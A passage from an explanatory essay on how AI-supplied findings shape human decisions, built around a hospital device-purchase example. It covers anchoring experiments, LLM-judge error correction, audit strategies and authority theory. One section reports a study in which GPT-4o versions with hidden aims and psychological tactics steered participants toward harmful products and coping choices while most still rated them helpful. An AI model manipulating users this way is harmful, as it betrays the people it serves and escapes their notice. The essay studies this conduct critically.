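|---|---|---|
| Judged before seeing the AI's assessment | 66.2% | 43.2% |
| Judged after seeing it | 36.8% | 34.2% |

People who judged first were far more accurate, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw the AI's wrong answer. The remaining difference, 43.2% against 34.2%, could easily be chance in groups of about 75. The screen may have caused part of the drop, because it started from the AI's assessment and asked people to confirm or change it.

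Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer. 58 gave the right one, so the remaining 67 must have chosen "medium". They apparently noticed that the AI's assessment didn't fit the witness statements but still trusted it enough to move towards it, which suggests that a wrong finding can shift people's judgment even when they doubt it.

The second experiment measured the size of this shift. Agudo and colleagues gave 260 Spanish speakers nine cases with clearer witness statements, and the AI was wrong in three of them. Participants gave their own judgment on a scale from 0 to 100.

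| Cases where the AI was wrong | Judged before seeing the AI's assessment | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses pointed to innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Witnesses pointed to guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |

Seeing the wrong assessment first moved people 9 to 10 points towards it, although the cases were easy. In the hospital, an error of that size on benefit would exceed device A's margin. Again, the protection from judging first didn't last. Once everyone had seen the AI's assessments, 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three of these cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

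In the first experiment, when the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who saw its assessment first got both cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first without it. In the second experiment, which had more cases and a finer scale, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Earlier studies had also found an advantage in judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who chose before seeing a wrong AI answer did better than those who saw it first, though the answer still had some influence on both groups.

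*First Impressions* reports a more recent result on order, using AI summaries instead of assessments. The summary had much less effect on people who had already read the reviews, while the reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second. When the two disagreed, the reviews moved opinion by 0.69 points more than the summary did. Reading the reviews after the summary therefore corrected much of the summary's influence, and reading them first prevented much of it. On the real Amazon page, however, the summary comes first, and shoppers may never reach the reviews.

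The hospital could have someone rate each device from the trial reports before opening the AI's ratings. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that it should also record that person's ratings and compare them with the AI's in a separate step, because someone who sees both and then settles on one number will probably move towards the AI's.

### Do people know that they have been influenced?

People can correct for an influence only if they know about it. After each product, Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the seller's description, the AI summary and the reviews by how much each had helped them decide. Participants ranked the reviews first by a wide margin and the AI summary equal to the seller's description.

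The team then compared these rankings with how far each source had actually moved the person's ratings. For willingness to buy, the ranking matched in 67.4% of cases. In 27.8%, participants underrated the AI summary's influence, ranking the reviews higher although the summary had moved their ratings more. They made the opposite mistake in 4.8%.

The team did not plan this analysis in advance, and it may overstate people's lack of awareness. Someone who reads a negative summary and then four negative reviews may lower the rating after the summary and leave it there after the reviews. The measure then attributes the whole change to the summary, although the person may reasonably consider the reviews more convincing.

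*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI that was set up to mislead people. The study randomly assigned 233 people to chat with one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version was instructed to help. Another had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a particular harmful option. The third had a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

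Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, for someone with stated needs and a fixed budget. Of the four options, one met those needs best, one was suspiciously cheap and might not exist, one exceeded the budget, and one had subscription fees that would exceed it over time. Other participants chose how to deal with an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Everyone rated their four options, chatted with the AI for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

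| | Helpful AI | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: found the AI helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned a possible ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
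| Emotional problems: found the AI helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned a possible ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the first row, 35.8% with the helpful AI and 62.3% with the hidden aim.)

The scenario fixed the buyer's needs and budget, and participants had the descriptions of all four options. The AI with a hidden aim still doubled the rate at which people switched to a harmful product, and most of them called it helpful. The share who noticed is probably higher than the table shows, because the researchers never asked about ulterior motives and counted only people who raised them in general comments.

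The psychological tactics roughly doubled the share of buyers who became suspicious, without making the AI more effective. Most of the tactics had little to do with false facts. In the purchase chats, 29.8% of messages from the AI using them tried to create pleasant feelings and 23.1% diverted attention, while only 3.9% contained made-up information. Restricting the AI to its findings, with only a rating for each criterion, would give it fewer ways to charm or distract buyers, though it could still report a false rating.

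### When people resist or correct the AI

The largest body of evidence suggests that people ignore AI advice more often than they should. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten data sets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. On average, the AI was right in 77% of cases.

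People who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time. Those who were right at first kept their answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. Out of 100 cases, there were about 21 in which only the AI was right at first and 13 in which only the person was. Advice would therefore correct about 7 mistakes (34% of 21) and cause about 3 (20% of 13).

These figures count only the errors that people had a chance to notice. The AI was wrong in about 23 cases out of 100, but its answer differed from the person's in only 13 of them. In the other 10 or so, the person had already made the same mistake, so the AI's answer seemed to confirm it.

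Berger and colleagues found further evidence that cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people as well. They simulated a different process, in which a person and the AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people given correct advice accept it. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

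This method was still 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, because the AI was right so often. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate. A hospital that wants the most correct answers overall would therefore choose this method, while one that cares most about catching the AI's errors would give people the advice.

People can also do better with an AI than without one. In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, the average forecast error fell by 34% to 41%, depending on the part of the experiment, after participants saw the recommended figures. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about the question a second time.

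In an online experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people working with an AI improved more, compared with working alone, when the AI had more information that their own judgments lacked. But the paper also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

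The AI helps the hospital most on criteria its staff know little about, but this is also where they are least able to recognise a wrong rating.

### Findings or a recommendation?

In most of these experiments, people received a recommendation or an overall assessment that they could accept, reject or partly follow. The hospital's formula uses each finding in full, as if someone had moved 100% of the way towards the AI's number. People's habit of discounting advice protects a verdict from wrong findings only if someone forms their own view of the facts and has the power to change a finding.

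None of these experiments compares people given an AI's findings with people given a recommendation based on the same findings, so they don't show which makes errors easier to notice. *First Impressions* comes closest to the hospital's arrangement because its summaries mostly contained findings. People followed the summaries to a considerable degree, but no comparison group received only a recommendation to buy.

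Four of Berger and colleagues' data sets include AI advice with an explanation, which is something between a recommendation and a set of findings. In a study of dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, adding an explanation did not improve on the recommendation alone. This is weak evidence about findings, since an explanation can highlight parts of an image without stating anything a doctor could check.

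Findings may be easier to check than recommendations. Staff can compare a safety rating of 70 with the trial report, whereas "buy device A" also depends on the unstated weight the AI gave to safety. But a recommendation can conflict with experience in a way that a single rating doesn't. A surgeon who has used both devices might object at once to "buy A" but see nothing odd in a benefit rating of 80.

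Whether people notice an error also depends on its size. Agudo and colleagues' AI contradicted nearly everything the witnesses said, and many people still moved towards its answer. In the hospital, an error of a few points in one rating can put the wrong device first, and someone checking the trial report would probably not notice the error.

The participants also had the evidence in front of them, whereas the people who set the hospital's weights may never read a trial report. Even a small effort can put people off looking further. In one part of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's figure. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 24.6% when it had ten. Some of the drop came from failed attempts, but 20 of the 69 participants did not obtain the figure in any of the ten rounds. Reading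 a trial report to check one rating takes much longer than typing ten characters.

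## Which checks protect a verdict from wrong findings?

Comparing one rating with a trial report can take hours, so a hospital can check only a few of the AI's findings. It gains most from checking the pivotal ones, whose correction would change the verdict. Staff don't know which findings are pivotal before checking them, but they can estimate how likely each one is to be pivotal.

### Choosing what to check

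Staff first divide the margin by each weight, as in the flip condition, to find how large an error on that criterion would change the verdict. They then ask how likely the AI is to make an error that large. The example of device A and the threshold of 70 assumes that earlier checks have shown the typical size (standard deviation) of the AI's errors on each criterion, and that devices of every quality are about equally common.

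| A's finding | Overrating that would flip the verdict | Typical error | Chance that a check flips the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | more than 6 points | 4 points | 7% |
| Safety | more than 10 points | 10 points | 16% |
| Cost | more than 15 points | 2 points | almost 0% |

The value of a check is then

value of a check = chance that it flips the verdict × cost of the wrong verdict

If wrongly buying A would cost the hospital $100,000, checking the safety rating is worth about $16,000, checking the benefit rating is worth about $7,000, and checking the cost rating is worth nothing. If each check costs $2,000 in staff time, the hospital should check safety first, even though benefit has the larger weight.

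Each check changes the value of the remaining ones. If staff find that A's safety is 64, not 70, its score falls to 71.2. A still passes, but it would now fail if the AI overrated its benefit by more than 2.4 points. The chance that checking benefit flips the verdict therefore rises from 7% to 27%.

Buying a device that deserves a score of 69 is also a smaller mistake than buying one that deserves 60. If the harm grows with every point below 70, the safety check is worth about four times as much as the benefit check, instead of a little over twice as much.

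Errors that are harmless alone can flip the verdict together, so the hospital should value checks in groups as well as one at a time, especially when they rest on the same source. If one trial supplies both the benefit and safety ratings, a misreading that raises both by more than 3.75 points flips A's verdict, and reading that trial once can expose both errors.

Rejected options need the same checks. Device C, which scored lower than A on every criterion, fails with a score of 68.6. If the AI underrated its safety by more than 4.7 points, the device should have passed. A hospital that checks only the devices it is about to buy would miss that error.

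*Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) estimates the dollar value of missing information in a similar choice, where a company divides tasks among language models of uncertain quality. In one calculation, basing the decision on better information instead of the available quality estimates is worth about $35,000. Where two allocations differ, the paper checks which estimates are uncertain enough to change the choice.

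Someone also has to estimate how likely each finding is to be wrong. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses signals from inside the language model to rank answers for review when people can check only about one in twenty. The model's stated confidence is a simpler guide, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that it tracks correctness better for some models and tasks than for others, and that reviewers who concentrate on low-confidence answers will see too few of the confident errors.

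A check can also introduce new errors if the checker rescores everything. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, guards against this in its instructions to the AI judge. The judge first answers a narrow factual question from supplied sources, without giving a score. It may then change an earlier score only if the new evidence alters a fact the score was based on, not because it has a new impression of the writing style.

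### What a random audit can find

Auditors often draw findings at random instead. If 5% of all findings are wrong, the chance that 59 random checks include at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 95%

A hospital that finds no errors in 59 checks can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the findings are wrong, but 1,000 findings could still contain nearly 50 errors.

Staff can correctly report that 99.5% of the findings are right while the verdict is wrong, because the 5 wrong findings out of 1,000 may be the ones that decide the outcome. A random check of 59 findings has only about a 26% chance of including any of those 5. Staff would have to check 450 findings for a 95% chance of including at least one, and the other errors might still be among the 550 they didn't check.

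Random checks still have two advantages. They measure the judge's error rates fairly, which a sample of suspicious findings doesn't, and they are hard to evade. If a supplier knows that staff check only ratings that could flip the verdict by themselves, it can exaggerate every rating by an amount too small to flip the verdict alone. A hospital that distrusts its supplier therefore has reason to check some findings at random.

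### Correcting a reported share

A random sample with human marks can do more than reveal errors. An earlier section showed how a judge's true and false positive rates turn the true share of met criteria into the reported share. Solving that formula for the true share gives

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. With a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, a reported share of 66% becomes (0.66 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 60%.

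The corrected figure is uncertain because the hospital estimates the two rates from a limited number of human marks. The 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend accounts for how many answers the AI judged, and how many correct and how many incorrect answers people tested it on. The combined uncertainty is divided by the difference between the two rates, so a difference of 0.6 makes the interval 1.7 times as wide, and 0.1 would make it ten times as wide.

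In simulations, the AI judged 1,000 answers and people marked 200 others, half of them correct and half incorrect. The corrected interval contained the true share of correct answers about 95% of the time, while an interval calculated from the AI's uncorrected marks almost never did. But the corrected interval is wide. For a reported share of 66%, it runs from about 50% to 70%, so the hospital could not tell whether the system had reached a pass mark of 65%.

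People could instead use those 200 marks to score a random sample of the answers directly. If the true share were 60%, the interval would be about 7 points either way instead of 10. Lee and colleagues show that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat direct marking, even when the AI can judge unlimited answers. Most of the judges in the tests reported earlier were right 70% to 81% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tried was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

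The correction also works only for averages over many answers. Suppose one answer meets 12 of 20 equally weighted criteria, so it should score 60 points. The judge gives it 66 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The correction removes the 6-point bias but raises the standard deviation to 14, so the corrected score is typically further from 60 than the uncorrected one. The formula is useful to a developer measuring a system over a thousand answers, but not to a hospital that needs to know which of a device's ratings is wrong.

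### One correction for two options

The formula remains valid if the true share differs between the answers people marked and those the AI judged, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. Measuring the rates once and using them for every system therefore assumes that they are the same for every system. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when they differ.

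Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, so Fiedler knew which answers were right. Two AI judges then marked the answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in points, with a minus sign where Gemma trailed. The estimate in the last column starts from human marks on each model's own answers and uses the AI judge only to refine them.

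| Subject and judge | True lead | AI's marks, uncorrected | One correction for both models | Separate corrections | Human marks, refined by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

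In biology, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead by a wide margin. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so a reader would have thought the result was settled.

A shared correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number, so it can never change their order. When the judge has the order wrong, the correction only widens the gap. The difference between Mistral Large's two rates was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the uncorrected gap of 12.7 points by 0.38 gives about 33, the figure in the table.

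Separate corrections avoided the confident error, but their interval, from −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to be useful. The last method found the right order in biology but overstated Gemma's lead, and three of its four biology intervals excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends checking for two warning signs: a small difference between the judge's two rates, and a difference that varies between the options. Both were present in biology. In mathematics the second sign was absent, since the variation could have been chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically tied. Checking for the signs also requires human marks for both options, which removes much of the reduction in work that made the shared correction attractive. When the signs appear, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for a method that gives a more convenient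 answer.

### Judges that are bad within limits

With few human marks, the estimated error rates can be far off by chance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit this error by restricting each rate to a range calculated from the human marks. The range is wide when there are few marks and narrows as more come in. Their program then searches for the true share, and the error rates within those ranges, that together make all the marks, human and AI, most probable.

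On two collections of real texts, about toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without such limits. That corresponds to a drop of only about 5% in the typical error. A version that sets separate limits depending on how confident the judge is about each answer cut the squared error by up to about 30%, or the typical error by about 16%, mostly when human marks were scarce.

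If the ranges exclude the true error rates, the estimate stays biased no matter how much data is added. Shen and colleagues show that when a system fails in 5% of cases, a mistaken range for the judge's false alarm rate distorts the estimate about 19 times as much as an equally mistaken range for the share of failures it catches. The method estimates one system's failure rate at a time, so comparing systems still requires human marks for each one.

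### Giving uncertain findings less weight

Instead of correcting the findings, some methods reduce the influence of the doubtful ones. Pan and colleagues, whose judge answers each criterion in six wordings, turn its disagreement with itself into a weight by *conformal calibration*, which ranks a new case against cases with known answers:

- They took about 2,000 findings for which they already had the correct answer. For each, they measured the distance between the share of wordings that produced "met" and the correct answer, counted as 1 or 0.
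- For a new finding, they take the majority answer and measure its distance from that share. If five of six wordings produced "met", the distance is 1/6.
- The new finding's weight is the share of known cases that were at least that far off. A unanimous finding has a distance of zero and gets a weight of 1. If a fifth of the known cases were off by 1/6 or more, a five-to-one finding gets a weight of 0.2.
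- They divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.

If the new cases resemble the known ones, the method guarantees that the chance of a finding being correct and still getting an initial weight of 0.1 or less is at most 10%. The same holds for any other weight, so the chance is at most 20% for a weight of 0.2 or less. But the method doesn't ensure that wrong findings lose influence, and a judge that makes the same mistake in all six wordings gets full weight.

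With each of three judges, the method matched people's preferences more often than equal weights did on five collections of paired answers. The gains ranged from 1.5 points (80.3% to 81.8%) to 13.4 points (62.5% to 75.9%). Part of the gain came from asking six times and taking the majority answer, which raised the score by as much as 5.7 points even with equal weights. Another part may come from breaking ties, which counted as half a correct choice and are probably more common with equal weights.

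Pan and colleagues compared their weights with equal ones, not with weights that people had chosen. In the hospital, the method would override people's choices. For example, if the AI's benefit ratings varied with the wording but its safety and cost ratings didn't, the hospital might multiply the weight people had put on benefit by 0.4.

| Weights (benefit, safety, cost) | Score for A | Score for B |
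|---|---|---|
| As the hospital wrote them: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 73 | 72 |
| After the discount: 0.29, 0.43, 0.29 | 70 | 72.9 |

B now ranks first, although no rating has changed and nobody at the hospital has decided that benefit matters less than safety. Relying on the other criteria is sensible if the AI really can't tell the devices apart on benefit, but the discount applies whenever the AI finds a criterion hard, even when a surgeon could settle the question in an afternoon. A maker whose device does little for patients would also gain from vague evidence on benefit. The hospital could keep its own weights and check the ratings on which the AI wavers.

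### Combining several judges

Another method trains a model to learn how much to rely on each of several judges. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten AI judges, each scoring answers on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. They trained two models to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. The better model explained 58% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges and 35% for the best single judge.

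The learned combinations were also less affected by biased judges. When the team made the judges too harsh, too generous or reluctant to use extreme marks, the share of variation explained by the simple average fell by as much as 40%, while the share explained by the learned models stayed fairly stable. Bias in the training ratings affected the learned models more. When half of those ratings came from raters who consistently leaned in one direction or avoided extreme marks, the models explained less than 40% of the variation.

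A language model played those raters, 14 characters including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and rated the answers as each of them might. In the trained model, truthfulness and clarity were among the most important qualities, and honesty and harmlessness were among the least. Importance was measured by statistical significance, which shows how strong the evidence is that a quality has some effect, not how large the effect is. Still, an organisation that had given harmlessness a heavy weight might find that it hardly affects the combined score, because the characters' priorities would have replaced its own.

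An organisation can keep its weights by having several judges assess the same criterion and combining only their findings. The number of judges is then little guide to how well the verdict is protected from wrong findings. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, describes an early system in which three AI judges all had to approve each item. One judge approved 99% of items, another 92% and the third 36%, so in effect the third judge decided alone.

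The team replaced the panel after testing ten candidate judges on items with planted defects, such as a wrong answer key or an invented fact. A hospital could do the same by adding a few altered trial reports to what the AI reads. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) adds that a judge's value depends on the panel it joins, because two judges with different names may give nearly the same findings. A new judge is worth adding if it catches planted errors that the current judges miss.

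### How good are the human checkers?

All these corrections assume the human marks are correct. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *DeepFact*. They recruited specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports. The specialists had posed the research questions themselves, in fields where each had published. The team hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and made most of these by inserting an error into a sentence.

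The specialists were right on 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims. The team had planted errors in 120 of them, so a person who called every claim unsupported would have been right 84% of the time.

The team then had an AI check the same claims. Where it disagreed with the specialist, it had to submit its reasoning and evidence, and the specialist compared the two cases and accepted the stronger one. After three rounds, with a better AI each time, accuracy had risen to 90.9%. The table shows what happened to the 143 hidden claims in the first round.

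| Specialist at first | AI | Specialist afterwards | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

When only the AI was right, the specialists accepted its answer in 32 of 40 cases, far more often than in Berger and colleagues' data, perhaps because most advisers there gave answers without evidence. The specialists also rejected 19 of the AI's 23 wrong answers on claims they had judged correctly. But both were wrong on 16 claims, and the procedure corrected none of them because only a disagreement triggers a review.

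Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The same specialists saw the same reports up to four times, and no comparison group looked again without an AI. The hidden claims were also mostly planted errors, which an AI may find more easily than naturally occurring errors.

The first marking took 65.5% of the specialists' hours on the main set of claims, and the later rounds took much less time. The full benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 expert hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. Reviewing only a random half of the disagreements in each round still brought accuracy to 85.3%.

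Inaccurate human marks can cancel the benefit of a correction. Suppose the people who test the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 mark a fifth of the answers wrongly. If their errors are independent of the judge's and half of the answers are truly correct, the judge's rates will appear to be 0.78 and 0.42. The formula then turns a reported share of 66% into 67%, when the true share is 60%, so the hospital would have paid for human marks and got a slightly worse estimate.

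### Rules for close calls

The hospital can also write rules that don't depend on finding the errors, for example by requiring a margin above the passing score of 70. If it buys only devices that score at least 76, and the AI's ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, a device that deserves just under 70 passes about 5% of the time instead of almost half. But the margin also rejects more good devices. One that deserves 75 fails 61% of the time instead of 9%.

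A gentler version gives no verdict when a score is close to the threshold. The hospital buys a device that scores above 76, rejects one that scores below 64, and has its staff check the rest. The table shows how wide this middle range must be to keep wrong approvals of a borderline device at about 5%, assuming the devices' true scores average 66 with a standard deviation of 5.

| Errors in the AI's ratings | Margin needed on each side | Devices without a verdict |
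|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 points | 57% |
| Fully shared | 10 points | 74% |

With errors this large, the AI's findings settle fewer than half of the cases. The rule is practical only if the hospital has few devices to consider or an AI that makes smaller errors. A result of "no verdict" also affects patients, who keep getting the old device while staff check the new one. If the errors are independent, a choice between two devices requires a lead of about 9 points, so A's lead of 1 point would count as a tie.

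A third rule is to publish the flip points with the verdict. For the ranking, the hospital would list the ratings at which A and B tie, such as 78 for A's benefit. These are easy to calculate from the formula. Publishing them helps a surgeon see which rating to question, and gives B's maker a reason to question it too, since rival suppliers gain from exposing each other's errors. The hospital should add that each flip point assumes the other ratings are correct.

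If the hospital publishes the flip points, makers of later devices can work out how much they need to exaggerate, so it should at least wait until it has decided. It will also have to answer one-sided challenges, since B's maker will ask for a second look at A's benefit rating but never at B's.

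## Who has made the decision when the facts come from an AI?

A hospital that requires a wide margin, checks some findings and publishes its flip points will still take most of the AI's findings on trust. Suppose the formula ranks device A first and the hospital's board signs the contract. Whether the board has made that decision depends on which of at least three possible meanings of "control" is used.

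The board has control in the sense that it has the right to decide. It can refuse A, buy B even though the formula favors A, or stop using the AI, and that right doesn't depend on any finding.

Control can also mean the power to change the outcome by choosing other weights. Whether the board has this power depends on the findings. If the board divided the weight among the three criteria at random, A would win a third of the time and B two thirds, while device C, which the AI rated below A on everything, would never win. The board's weights can change whether a device passes the threshold of 70 only when the AI rates it above 70 on some criteria and below 70 on others, because a score is a weighted average and always lies between the device's lowest and highest finding.

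The board and the AI can both have the power to change the same verdict. The board could put B first by moving a little more than 0.05 of the weight from benefit to safety, and the AI could do the same by rating A's benefit just over 2 points lower. So knowing who could have changed the verdict doesn't tell us who made it.

Finally, control can mean the power to notice a wrong finding and reject it. For that, the board needs the evidence, someone who can read it, enough time, and a rule that allows staff to change a rating. In the experiments on reliance, many people moved towards an AI's wrong answer even with the evidence in front of them, and a board that sees only the numbers 80, 70 and 60 has much less information for spotting an error.

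### The right to decide and the real decision

Someone can keep the right to decide but lose control of the decision. In a standard economic account of this, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but limited control over them, and top managers often approve whatever their divisions propose.

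In their model, a principal hires an agent to look into several projects that seem identical at first. At least one would do the principal serious harm, so she won't choose blindly. Each of them may or may not find out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she picks the best project for her, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent finds out, he proposes the project he likes best, and she accepts it, because on average it is worth something to her and refusing it leaves her with nothing. Leaving aside what it costs her to find out, she can expect

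E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Here B is the value of her best project, E is the probability that she is informed, and e is the probability that the agent is. The term α is the share of B that she gets, on average, from the agent's favourite project, and it measures how well their interests match.

Suppose the board informs itself about 20% of purchases, the AI is informed about 90%, and α is 0.7. The board then expects 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.70 of the best possible value. If it refused every proposal it couldn't assess, it would get only 0.20, so following the AI is sensible. The board has formal authority over all 100 of every 100 purchases, but it really decides 20 and approves the AI's choice in 72. In the other 8, neither the board nor the AI knows enough, and the hospital buys nothing.

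The board regains its real authority by informing itself. Knowing everything, instead of relying on the AI, is worth (1 − α × e) × B to the board, or 37% of the best device's value in this example. If a better AI raises e to 0.99 and α to 0.95, full knowledge is worth only 6%. A board that would have to spend 10% of that value to inform itself should do so with the first AI but not with the second. As the AI improves, the board therefore has good reason to hand over more of its real authority, even though its rights stay the same.

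The model assumes that the principal knows α, whereas a hospital has to estimate it. A board that overestimates how well the AI serves its aims will check too little, and so may not discover its mistake.

According to Aghion and Tirole, a principal with too many activities to supervise ends up endorsing many projects that are not the best for her. They add that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it, because by then it is too late to investigate.

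In the model, the principal also has a reason to stay uninformed, because a human subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. An AI presumably doesn't work less carefully because staff check its findings, so this reason matters less for the hospital.

An uninformed principal can still get some use from her formal authority. In an example in a footnote by Aghion and Tirole, an agent who can prove what each project is worth might propose one that would harm the principal. She can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful project. Likewise, a hospital board that can't read a trial could refuse any device unless the AI points to the passage that reports deaths and a nurse confirms what it says. This works only with verifiable evidence, because an agent can always claim that a project is harmless.

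The split between weights and findings also changes the agent's role. Aghion and Tirole's agent proposes the project he prefers, whereas the hospital's AI supplies ratings, which the formula turns into a proposal using the board's own weights. This should make α higher than if the AI recommended a device using its own weights. The remaining mismatch comes from the findings.

### Choosing the aims and leaving the means to experts

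Political philosophers face the same problem on a larger scale, because few voters can judge the economics or medicine behind a law. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to try, since one vote hardly affects an election and becoming informed takes a lot of work.

Thomas Christiano (2012), in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, argues that citizens are still "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's basic aims, meaning the things they value for their own sake and the trade-offs between them. Experts, officials and legislators then work out how to achieve those aims. For example, economists would estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, and citizens would decide how many lost jobs to accept in return for better pay. These trade-offs correspond closely to the hospital's weights.

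Christiano gives two main reasons for dividing the work in this way:

- People learn about their values and interests in everyday life, so they need less special training to choose aims than to design policies.
- People's backgrounds and interests affect their choice of aims more than they affect scientific theories, so each person has more at stake in being counted when society chooses its aims.

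Christiano (2015) writes in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* that people disagree too much about values for any public standard to identify moral experts.

The arrangement keeps citizens in control only if the people who carry out the aims pursue them faithfully and base their decisions on the best available knowledge. Christiano lists four mechanisms that help meet both conditions, and each has a counterpart in the hospital.

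| Mechanism | How it works among citizens and experts | A counterpart in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Solidarity | People trust experts who share their aims or background | A doctor on the staff who wants what the board wants |
| Overlapping understanding | People with partly shared knowledge pass ideas from one field to the next | A nurse who can read a trial report and explain it to the board |
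| Competition | Rival parties and groups expose one another's errors | A second supplier with different interests |
| Sanctions | Those who fail pay a price | The hospital can end the supplier's contract |

Christiano later accepted an objection by the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija. In his original account, a society was democratic if experts faithfully pursued the citizens' aims, even if the citizens had no idea whether they did. He now holds that citizens also need reasonable confidence that others are pursuing their aims, and a way to respond when that confidence fails. For this they need "alarm bells", such as an outcry among researchers when a party relies on bad science, but they don't need to understand the science themselves.

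By this standard, a board that sets its weights is not in control if it never hears how accurate the findings are, even if every finding happens to be right. It could be in control without reading any trials, provided that someone independent would warn it about bad findings. A second AI is a poor check if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as AI judges often do.

### How much evidence is enough?

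Christiano's division requires that people can separate choosing aims from establishing facts. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, disputes this in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argues that a scientist who accepts a claim on uncertain evidence has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be healthy as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

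Her main example is a finding that looks purely factual. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, or none. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

A scientist has to call each doubtful slide "tumour" or "no tumour". Too many wrong "no tumour" findings make dioxin look safer than it is and lead to weak rules, while too many wrong "tumour" findings lead to needlessly strict ones. Officials used one industry-funded re-examination of the slides to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

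An AI that answers yes or no makes the same kind of choice. Suppose the hospital's safety criterion is now "serious complications are rare", and the AI says "yes" if it considers this at least a certain percentage likely. The cut-off implies a view of how much worse one error is than the other. If a wrong "yes" is k times as bad as a wrong "no", the AI should say "yes" only when the probability p satisfies

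p > k ÷ (k + 1)

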